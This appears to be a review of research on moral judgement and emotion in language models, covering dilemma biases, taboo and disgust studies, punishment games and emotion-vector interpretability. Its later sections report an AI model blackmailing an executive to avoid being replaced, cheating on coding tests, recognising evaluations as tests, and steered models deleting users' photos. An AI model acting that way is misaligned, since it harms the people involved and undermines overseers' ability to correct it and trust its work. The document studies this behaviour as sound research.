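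Instructions also changed the rate of omission bias considerably. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, although action bias rose from 6% to 14%. Omission bias fell to 21% when the models stated a moral principle first. It rose to 40% when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they imagined the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early "no" leads a model to rationalize inaction. Because the rate varies this much with the instructions, it does not reflect a fixed weight that the models give to harm.

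### Word, position and verdict

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effects of answer format more finely by testing ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 established dilemmas. Huang varied whether the model was asked if it approved of a course of action or if it opposed it, whether "yes" or "no" appeared first, and whether neutral labels replaced both words.

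Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias against "yes" of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and the order of the options for 0.21. When the labels were neutral, the model did not significantly favour either approving or rejecting, so its "no" answers were weak evidence of what it judged right. Most of the bias disappeared when reasoning was switched on.

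GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias when Huang only reversed the question, but with neutral labels it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. So the "no" bias that Cheung and colleagues found is not a general property of newer models, and reversing the question is not enough to show that a model is unbiased.

Letting models answer in their own words avoids these problems. Huang asked models to state their decisions this way and had other models classify the replies. In 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, the model committed to one course of action, and two families of judging models agreed on 99.3% of the classifications. The decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, typically at 0.87. Researchers comparing models with people on sacrificial dilemmas should probably start by having both groups answer in their own words.

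### Outcomes, suffering and family ties

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed the content of dilemmas while averaging over question formats and the order of the options. In a typical dilemma, a gang has taken hostages who can be saved only by killing its leader. One kind of change spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and a third turns strangers into the agent's family.

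In the unchanged dilemmas, 19 of 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule, and newer releases from most developers leaned further that way. Each kind of change made nearly all the models more willing to break it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The same changes also made people more willing to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties shifted answers by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit benefits by 8.3. For the models, by contrast, explicit benefits had the largest average effect and family ties the smallest.

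The models are sensitive to the same factors as people but weigh them differently. Neither a preference for inaction nor a habit of saying "no" would produce this pattern, because the available actions stayed the same and the formats were balanced. The order of the weights also gives the prediction some indirect support, since a system without affect might well respond more to stated benefits than to whose family is in danger. However, vivid descriptions of suffering made the models more willing to break the rule. These descriptions concerned the people whom the act would help, so emotional language favoured the sacrifice, whereas in Greene's theory emotion mostly works against it.

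The comparison is limited because the human survey was small and every change gave a reason to break the rule. A model could have been responding to added emphasis of any kind, which researchers could check by adding equally vivid but irrelevant details. Agreement with people on the unchanged dilemmas also poorly predicted whether a model would react to the changes as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the unchanged dilemmas, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61, the highest figure among six models that Sauter and Schirmer highlight.

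### Discussion between models

Groups of people tend to accept more sacrifices than individuals do. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of it then discussed them for six rounds and tried to agree, and afterwards each copy gave a private rating.

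Discussion made the models rate personal harms as more acceptable. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high when models worked in groups as when they worked alone. Ratings of impersonal harms did not change significantly. All six models showed the effect, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

The models must have processed personal and impersonal harms differently, because a fixed refusal or a constant preference for inaction would not change in this selective way. This is one part of the distinction people make, but the reasons for the shift seem to differ from people's. In an earlier study that used the CNI model, human groups became more sensitive to consequences, whereas the groups of language models became less sensitive to norms or more impartial between strangers and people close to the agent, depending on the language model.

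One proposed explanation for the human effect is that being with others reduces stress and negative emotion. If the models have no such states, something else produced their similar result. Repetition might be enough, since each round adds more argument to the text that the model continues from. Having a single copy reconsider its own answer for six rounds would test this. A model's refusal when tested alone does not reliably predict what several copies will recommend together.

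### Famous cases and new ones

If a model's training text contains the test material, a problem researchers call contamination, the model can learn the usual answers to the trolley cases without learning the distinction between them. A model that had memorized the sentence "most people would throw the switch but would not push" could give the majority answer every time, which would produce exactly GPT-4o's scores of 100% and 0%. A model that does distinguish the cases could get the same scores if it varies its answers too little, as many models do.

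Contamination affects the studies unequally. The prompt that only named the trolley problem required the model to recall it. Huang acknowledges that the models had plausibly seen the 20 dilemmas, but comparing a model's answers to different forms of the same question is still informative, because the model would be familiar with every form. Lee and colleagues rewrote public scenarios into new pairs, which reduces the problem. Comparisons between a model's rate of acceptance and people's are the most vulnerable to contamination, and testing the prediction depends on them.

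Researchers can check in two ways whether a model is relying on its familiarity with famous cases. They can write new cases with the old structure, like the one in the brewery, and collect fresh human answers before publishing them. They can also keep the familiar wording and change the structure, such as by saying that the five people on the track are already dead. A model that still throws the switch is responding to the words of the famous case. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found larger models fairly close to people on driverless-car dilemmas, including in their preference for saving more lives, but the original experiment was widely publicized, so the models may have seen its results in training.

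### What is left of the prediction

The prediction fails for current assistants in general. The four models Cheung and colleagues tested chose inaction more often than people did, and GPT-4o refused the push under every wording Himmelreich tried. The acceptance rates of o3-mini and o3 show that refusal is not universal, but o3's rate of 43% is below the average for website visitors in the 42-country study.

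Findings from the patients with childhood damage suggested that a system which had never had affect would approve even of selfish wrongs. Barabadi and colleagues included three such acts: keeping the money from a lost wallet, lying on a résumé, and meeting a judge socially to win a case. Both models rejected all three, though 35% of the people would have met the judge. This strictness is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral rules cannot be learned without feeling.

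None of this shows that affect is unnecessary for the human distinction, since a model's refusal to push may derive from the aversion of the people who wrote its training text or supplied preferences for post-training. Post-training could also hide a base model's tendency to endorse sacrificing people more often. To test the prediction fairly, researchers would ask a model all four kinds of question about new cases, both before and after post-training. If the base model already rated shoving the man as worse than opening the vent, text alone would have been enough to teach the distinction. If the difference appeared only after post-training, the model would have needed moral labels or other feedback to learn it.

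## Testing language models on disgust, taboo and anger

Sacrificial dilemmas specify who will live and who will die, so a model can answer them by weighing those facts. Psychologists have tied some other moral judgements more closely to emotion. Many people condemn taboo acts that seem to hurt nobody. Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, may make people judge more harshly, and anger at unfairness may lead them to punish a stranger at their own expense. If these judgements depend on affect, they should be harder for an affect-free system to reproduce than a preference for saving five lives over one.

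### Harmless taboos in people

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 adults and children about acts that offend many people without hurting anyone, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. The participants came from richer and poorer communities in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. The researchers counted a condemnation as moral if the person wanted others to stop or punish the act and thought it wrong regardless of local custom.

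Turiel held that moral wrongs always involve harm or injustice. If so, nobody who saw these acts as harmless should have judged them morally wrong. Students at elite universities fitted that prediction, treating the acts as breaches of convention or matters of taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned the acts morally, and how they felt about an act predicted their verdict better than how harmful they thought it was.

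Miller and colleagues cite this result among the evidence that affect helps to cause moral judgement. By itself, the result is only a correlation, since an act may upset people because they already think it wrong. The result also means that human judgements of a harmless taboo depend heavily on who is asked.

The best-known example of a harmless taboo violation comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and feel closer afterwards. When participants condemned the siblings, an experimenter argued against their reasons, for example by reminding anyone who mentioned inbreeding that the siblings had used contraception. The share of participants who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% at first to 32%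 by the end. Many others ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, which Haidt and his co-authors called moral dumbfounding. In Haidt's explanation, a flash of revulsion produces the verdict, and people look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reply in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that most people don't believe the story. They asked 24 students how believable its claims were. The students largely accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but tended to doubt that the act would do no harm. Such doubts can persist after people hear arguments against them. In a 1980 experiment, people read case histories suggesting that risk-taking affects how well firefighters do their job. The researchers then completely discredited the evidence, but the participants still judged as if the link were real.

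When an experimenter insists that nobody was hurt, participants may also stop mentioning harm out of politeness and so appear to have run out of reasons. They may have other reasons that contraception doesn't address, such as a rule against sex between relatives. After accounting for these beliefs, Royzman and colleagues estimated the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero. In an earlier study by Royzman's group, people condemned the siblings' act more if they saw more harm in it, but not if they were more easily disgusted.

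*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* extends this idea to moral judgement in general. Its opening example is a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. The verb is made up, but readers condemn the man because the sentence describes someone acting on purpose and a vulnerable victim. On this view, people who condemn a taboo act probably see a victim, even if the researcher does not.

The objection is serious, particularly because, as *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) points out, direct evidence for dumbfounding was limited to one study. It means a model could match people's condemnation of Julie and Mark by tracking suspected harm, without anything like disgust. But it does not overturn the 1993 result, in which researchers asked about harm and found that feelings predicted the verdict better than harm did.

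### Harmless taboos in models

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes a test of GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless taboo violations. The models answered much as people do, but condemned the acts slightly less and were less inclined to favor preventing them. Their ratings of wrongness tracked how much an act would bother someone rather than how harmful they rated it. Haidt and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their participants, though not in the elite students.

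This is good evidence that a system can learn the pattern from text, including the surprising fact that condemnation does not always depend on harm, but it is poor evidence that the models had any emotional reaction. People who write about eating a pet tend to call it both revolting and wrong. A model that has learned this will rate the act high on both disgust and wrongness, so the ratings will agree even if neither influences the other.

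The models' leniency has at least two possible explanations. They may have accepted the stories as written, whereas people suspect hidden harm. Or their training text and post-training may have made their judgements closer to those of the elite students than to those of the other participants. Asking a model the believability questions from Royzman and colleagues would help to separate these explanations, because a model that fully accepts the siblings' happy ending has one less reason to condemn them.

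The Julie and Mark case is also famous, so new cases would be a better test. Suppose a man's front step is icy. He could spread sand on it, spread his late mother's ashes on it without anyone knowing, or shovel the snow onto his neighbour's step, where she might slip. Spreading the sand or the ashes hurts nobody, but many people would find the use of the ashes upsetting. If a model's judgements depend only on harm, it should rate the ashes about the same as the sand and rate only the shovelling as wrong. If it has learned how people react to such acts, it should rate using the ashes as wrong too, and the researcher can compare the difference between its ratings for ashes and sand with the difference in people's ratings.

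### Condemning an act and then helping with it

A second study in the same paper tested GPT-5 as an agent that could act on a user's request. The model consistently condemned the taboo acts but frequently helped when a user asked directly, which the paper treats as a gap between moral judgement and moral action. In a control scenario where the user stated a malicious intention, the model refused every time.

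The gap between GPT-5's verdicts and its conduct may be smaller than it looks. A hotel receptionist can disapprove of an affair and still hand over the room key, because she doesn't think it is her business to prevent it. Haidt and colleagues asked separately whether an act was wrong and whether anyone should interfere, and in the first study the models' answers supported interference less than people's did. GPT-5 may have learned in post-training to refuse help with harm and otherwise to leave adults to their own choices. Its verdicts would then depend on how upsetting an act is, and its conduct on whether the act would hurt someone.

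A researcher could first ask the model whether it would be wrong to help with the act. If its answer is yes and it then helps, its judgement did not guide its conduct. If its answer is no, helping is consistent, although users who saw only its condemnation of the act might still be surprised. People should answer the same questions, since they also help friends do things they find distasteful.

### Incidental disgust in people

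In the taboo stories, the act itself causes the disgust. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt tested incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the act. They hypnotised volunteers and told them they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word, such as "often". The volunteers later judged wrongdoing more harshly if its description contained the word. A few even disapproved of a student representative who had only tried to choose interesting discussion topics. Other researchers reported similar effects with foul smells, dirty rooms and bitter drinks.

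The effect now looks much weaker. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin conducted a meta-analysis of 50 studies and found that incidental disgust made moral judgements harsher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Little or no effect remained after they corrected for researchers' tendency to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Simone Schnall, Haidt and others replied that the effect occurs, but only under certain conditions, such as when people don't realize where their disgust comes from.

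The meta-analysis does not apply to integral disgust, so revulsion at what Julie and Mark did could still affect how people judge them. But it does affect how to interpret tests of incidental disgust in models. If a bad smell barely affects people's moral judgements, a model that ignores the smell resembles people more closely than one that becomes much harsher.

### Adding an emotion to the story

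In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and had GPT-5.1 add one of six positive and one of six negative emotions to each. For example, the narrator of "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting" felt joy in one version and remorse in another. Seven models then rated each version's acceptability from 1 to 7.

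A second set of 1,008 claims came in groups of four similar sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same emotion. Saim and Jiang counted the group as reversed if the unreasonable claims then got the higher average rating.

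| | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
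| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

The strongest models' average ratings hardly changed. However, GPT-5.1's shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so its ratings of individual situations often changed, and the changes partly cancelled out. Some of these changes could be random variation or a response to the rewriting, which also changed the grammar of some sentences. Having a model rate the original sentences twice would show how much its answers vary without any added emotion.

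Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts, but their evidence comes from only four people, who each rated 100 situations. The four disagreed with one another, and negative emotions lowered one person's ratings by 0.26 points while raising another's by 0.85. They also rated all three versions of each situation, so they could notice that only the emotion had changed and decide to ignore it, whereas the models rated each version separately. The data suggest that emotions affect people's ratings less than Qwen-3-8B's, but cannot show that they have no effect on people.

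The added emotion also belongs to the narrator, unlike a smell in the judge's room. Narrators who feel remorse have noticed that they may be doing something wrong. Some sentences gave the emotion as a motive, with phrases such as "out of compassion". Compassion raised the models' ratings most, and remorse also raised them, although it is unpleasant. Those shifts make sense if the models were using the emotion as evidence about the narrator's character. A reversal between an anniversary and an affair is harder to defend, because the same emotion appeared in both.

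### Adding an emotion with no bearing on the case

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing incidental emotion. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative items in each set. The texts, written in the second person, described things such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. In the first test, the researchers gave models a text, followed by the word "Later" and a moral question, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

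Llama-3.2-3B chose the clearly right action about 30 percentage points less often with a negative text in the prompt than with no extra text. But no model's rate was more than about 9 points lower with negative texts than with neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any text to the prompt, even an account of someone getting ready for work, so it reflects instability more than an effect of emotion.

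When the models judged other people's everyday behaviour, emotion had a clearer effect. Negative texts made Gemma-3-4B more likely to call an action wrong, by 48 percentage points compared with no text and 53 compared with neutral text. On longer, more complicated stories, the texts still changed the models' verdicts, but in no consistent direction. The images had weaker effects than the texts.

Most of these models were small, and the answers of GPT-4.1, the strongest, shifted less than those of the others. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect and increased it in two model families. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering didn't help much either. In one case, it reasoned that a roommate's poor hygiene might have put the user in a bad mood, and considered this when deciding what the user would do.

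Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced disgust in Qwen3-4B either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by steering, which alters the model's internal activity directly. Both methods made the model condemn the acts in moral stories more severely overall, but with either one it still judged more harmful acts more harshly than less harmful ones. The disgust seems to have increased condemnation overall without replacing harm as a consideration.

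Prompting and steering differed more clearly in gambling tasks. After a prompt describing even mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. Steering it towards fear made it more cautious, but its choices still depended on the likely winnings. Tak and colleagues observed that a prompted model reasons calmly and then uses the emotion as a premise, as in "because I feel X, I choose Y". It behaves as if it were applying a theory of how frightened people choose, and it avoids risk more than they do.

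### Why words may affect a model more than moods affect people

People can discount a feeling when they know where it came from. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people surveyed by telephone on rainy days were less satisfied with their lives than people surveyed on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Tak and colleagues note that moods influence people more when their source is not obvious. A prompt that mentions disgust makes the source obvious, so a person who read it would probably discount the feeling.

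An affect-free model has no background mood that could go unnoticed, so it can receive emotion only as information, and prompts usually include information for a reason. Exam questions, instructions and advice columns rarely mention a foul smell unless it matters, so a model could learn to use such details wherever they appear. People also tend to assume that details mentioned in conversation are relevant, but they know that most of what they smell and feel during a day has nothing to do with the question they have just been asked.

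The way people write about emotion may add to the effect. People who write that they were disgusted often go on to condemn whatever disgusted them, so the emotion in such passages is integral. A small model may learn a loose link between disgust words and condemnation, and apply it even when the disgust came from something unrelated, such as a blocked drain. A stronger model may keep better track of what the disgust was about, which would explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 shifted less. Shaw and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that writers often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. A model trained to predict text may then predict worse conduct after a bad morning, and recommend what it predicts.

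Researchers could test the first of these explanations by keeping the emotion word and changing the object of the emotion. In one version, the judge is disgusted by a drain outside the courtroom, and in the other by what the defendant did. A model that tracks the object of an emotion should become harsher only in the second version, while one that responds to the word alone should become harsher in both.

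### Anger at unfairness

In third-party punishment, an observer pays to punish someone for treating a stranger unfairly. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2004 that many people do this in experiments. Anger is the usual explanation, since the observer gains nothing material by punishing. Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough raised doubts about the human evidence in 2013. They removed several features of earlier experiments that might have encouraged punishment, such as asking people to decide in advance what they would do. Victims still punished, but witnesses did not, and the witnesses felt more envy of the selfish player than moral anger.

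In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on a version of this game. Two players earn 30 points together, and the first decides how to split them, from 15 each to 20 for the first player and 10 for the second. An observer with 10 points sees the split and rates how pleasant their feeling is and how aroused they are, each from −100 to +100. The observer can then pay between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the first player's earnings, and rates their feelings again afterwards. Each participant saw all 60 combinations of split and cost.

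The participants were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and 4,068 simulated agents. To create the agents, four models each played the game 1,017 times, with a prompt that gave the age, gender and personality scores of one of the human participants. Because only four models were tested, the large number of agents is little evidence of how other models would behave.

People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more often than people. Their rate of punishment jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high, so they treated a one-point departure from equality almost like a five-point one. The table's first column gives the correlation between how pleasant the observer's feelings were after an unfair split and how often they punished. The second gives the estimated effect of cost on punishment, where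 a more negative number means that a higher cost discouraged punishment more.

| | Pleasantness and punishment | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | −0.18 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | −0.23 |

In every model except GPT-3.5, reported feelings were much more closely linked to punishment than in people. GPT-3.5 was also unusual in reporting bad feelings about fair splits and punishing more when punishment cost more. As punishment became more expensive, people's feelings had less influence on whether they punished, but the statistical link between reported feelings and punishment grew stronger in the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

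Liu and colleagues describe the models as putting emotion before cost, but a simple rule, "punish any unequal split", would also explain much of the data. Under that rule, a model's punishment rate would jump at a 16:14 split, stay high as splits became more unequal, and change little with the cost of punishing. The models also had nothing to lose. Each point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan to people, but to a model it was just a number in a prompt. The models' weak sensitivity to cost may reflect this lack of stakes more than the strength of anything like anger.

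The correlations are also hard to interpret because the personality scores in the prompts included measures of emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. If a prompt describes a character as very sensitive to injustice, that description could lead the model both to report a worse feeling and to punish, without the reported feeling influencing the decision.

### What asking about feelings adds to the prompt

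To test whether emotion affected the decision, Liu and colleagues removed the questions about feelings. Both people and models punished less without them. The drop was about as large in o3-mini as in people, and larger in the other three models. They take this as causal evidence that the models use emotion to guide their choices, and argue that patterns in the training text cannot explain the result.

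The experiment shows that asking about feelings changed the models' decisions, but not that an emotional state inside the model caused the change. When a model writes that its feeling is −80, that number becomes part of the text it continues from. In human writing, people are more likely to punish someone after saying they are furious. A model that learned this pattern would punish more after writing the number, even if the number didn't reflect any emotional state. Patterns in the training text could therefore explain the result.

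Asking an observer how they feel about a split also implies that the split is something to have feelings about. Liu and colleagues controlled for part of this by having 66 people answer simple sums on the same kind of grid. The sums did not change how often people punished, so the effect did not come from using the grid. They report this comparison only for people, and even in people it does not show whether a question about fairness, with no mention of feeling, would have had the same effect.

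Models can also describe feelings that have little connection to their decisions. The Harvard Ash Center describes research led by Sarah Hubbard in which models expressed anguish over moral dilemmas and then chose very consistently, which the researchers call "shedding crocodile tears". This pattern is a reason not to treat a model's report of its feelings as a measurement of them. It doesn't prove that the anguish was empty, because people also sometimes agonize over decisions that were never in doubt.

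A few changes to the punishment game would help to separate the possibilities:

1. Give models the sums as well. If these raise punishment too, extra text in the prompt is enough to produce the effect.
2. Ask the model how fair the split is. If this works as well as asking about feelings, drawing attention to the injustice is enough.
3. Ask how a different, uninvolved person would feel. If punishment rises by the same amount, the model does not need to attribute the feeling to itself.
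4. Let the model report its feeling, then replace the number with a calmer one before it decides.

The fourth change tests most directly whether the model's written report influences its decision. Suppose a model rates a 17:13 split at −80 and the researcher changes the rating to −5. If the model then punishes less often, the rating was influencing its decision. If it punishes as often as before, the rating had little influence, and the researcher would have to look inside the model for what produced both the rating and the punishment.

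## Looking inside models for states that act like emotions

A model's words are poor evidence of whether it is affect-free. It can describe anguish that has no bearing on its choice, and something that works like an emotion could influence its choice without showing in its reply. Researchers can learn more by examining the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They can use these to find out whether the model represents emotions and whether those representations affect what it does, but not whether it feels anything.

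A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token it reads and revises that list at each successive layer of the network. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and the point lies further along a direction when that concept matters to the text. An emotion vector is a direction that corresponds to an emotion concept, such as fear or pride.

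### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

The most extensive study comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, about 205,000 in all. One topic was a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, speech and circumstances.
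2. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. They averaged this activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, and then over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions. This removed what the stories had in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.
4. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions in which it varied most. They then removed any part of the emotion vectors that lay along those directions.

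If each list had only three numbers, the average for fear stories might be (6, 3, 7) and the average for all stories (4, 3, 2). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2, 0, 5). If neutral dialogues differ mainly in the first number, perhaps because it reflects sentence length, the last step sets that number to zero and leaves (0, 0, 5). The direction for fear then lies along the third number, so a researcher can measure it in any new text by checking that number.

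The vectors could have picked up emotional vocabulary instead of meaning. To check this, the researchers used a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants more. They then raised the dose in the message from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, while the user still sounded cheerful. Activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, showing that the vector was responding to the danger the dose posed to the user.

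The vectors also differed from each other much as human emotions do. The main difference among them correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are (0.81), and the next correlated with ratings of arousal (0.66). The researchers did not find this surprising, because much simpler representations of word meaning show similar patterns.

### Steering preferences and conduct

To test whether the vectors affected the model's choices, the team first asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The team then added an emotion vector to the model's internal activations while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised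 the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of the time, and a deficit of 303 means winning about 15%. Steering could therefore turn an even choice into a clear preference. This somewhat resembles Damasio's somatic markers, good or bad feelings that attach to an option and change its appeal. However, the researchers added the vector to the words that described the activity, so it may have changed what the activity seemed to involve. For example, formatting a spreadsheet may have become less appealing because it seemed to take place in a hostile atmosphere.

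The team also steered the model in a test of whether it would commit blackmail. In the scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
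|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers steered the model strongly away from "desperate" to about 70% when they steered it strongly towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation, so a reader of the transcript would have missed the cause.

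Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects did not simply depend on whether an emotion was pleasant. Strong steering towards "angry" made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations. This resembles the findings from patients with vmPFC damage, who endorsed more harm and showed no bodily response beforehand. But steering away from nervousness can also add its opposite, so the model may have become overconfident rather than just losing a warning signal.

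These experiments measured preferences and conduct, not moral verdicts. The closest link to moral judgement is the observation that the "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms of keeping young, poorer players spending on a game with gambling-like features, after a user had asked for ways to do so. The researchers did not test whether the model would have judged the request differently without that activity.

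Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no persistent emotional state. The same vectors applied to the user, to fictional characters and to Claude.

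The team also trained a detector to find a speaker's lasting emotions, including hidden ones. It did well on specially written dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A language model can look back at earlier text, so it may work out a character's emotion afresh each time. The researchers acknowledge that a persistent state could exist in a form their methods miss.

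### Emotion vectors in open models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) also found similar vectors in two small open models, whose internal activity anyone can examine. The main difference among the vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. The correlation with arousal reached 0.45 with stories written by one of the models, but only 0.21 with stories written by the other.

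*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's procedure more closely, using 205,200 new stories and the base model Gemma 2 27B. The correlation with pleasantness was 0.72. This model had no post-training, so pretraining on text alone can produce such vectors. Hollowell also found a correlation of 0.48 in the model's token embeddings, which do not depend on context, so part of the pattern comes from the ordinary meanings of words.

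Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect behaviour, and the evidence from open models is mixed. *Under Pressure* (2026) describes a pilot with only four prompts, in which adding a "pressure" vector made a two-billion-parameter model more likely to take a shortcut (59% against 52%) but a smaller model less likely (12% against 16%).

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports much larger effects. The researchers found a vector for pain in 25 open models and tested its effect on Qwen 2.5 models that had to choose between two buttons. Steered or fine-tuned models chose to delete a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% for unsteered models. They did so even when the button offered no relief. The researchers therefore think the vector disrupted the models' avoidance of harm, rather than making them try to escape a painful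 state. Random vectors and a fear vector of the same size had much weaker effects.

### A shared circuit for good and bad

Emotion vectors might help a model mark some acts as morally wrong, but the model could also judge morality with the same mechanisms it uses for everything else. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, investigated this in 14 open models by studying attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

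The models completed phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". The researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "right" and "wrong". They then copied the output of one attention head from the good version into the bad version and measured how much the verdict changed. In each model, they picked the ten heads that stood out most on moral phrases.

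Next, they tested those heads on 227 new pairs of phrases, which five people had sorted by type. Some pairs concerned morality, while others concerned prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion) or evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic). Another group described things without judging anyone's conduct.

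For each pair, the researchers calculated these ten heads' share of the total effect of all the heads. They divided the average share for moral pairs by the average share for the other kinds of norm. The ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the phrase ended in "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The heads that moved moral verdicts therefore accounted for about as large a share of the total effect in judgements of prudence, manners, taste and evidence.

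Disabling these ten heads also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts in 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used test. Disabling ten random heads removed 1% to 3%. Without the word "morally", the ten heads also accounted for just as large a share of the scoring of phrases about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. Liga and colleagues call them a general evaluation circuit.

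Even so, the models could identify which standard applied. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", the most probable of the five standards matched people's choice 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing the direction linked to moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

The models may still distinguish mocking a child from avoiding a host, even if they use the same mechanism to judge both. Liga and colleagues did not test the moral/conventional distinction itself, because they did not ask the models about permission or local custom. A model that classifies greeting the host as etiquette could use that classification when asked whether the host's permission matters, even if the classification played little part in its first verdict.

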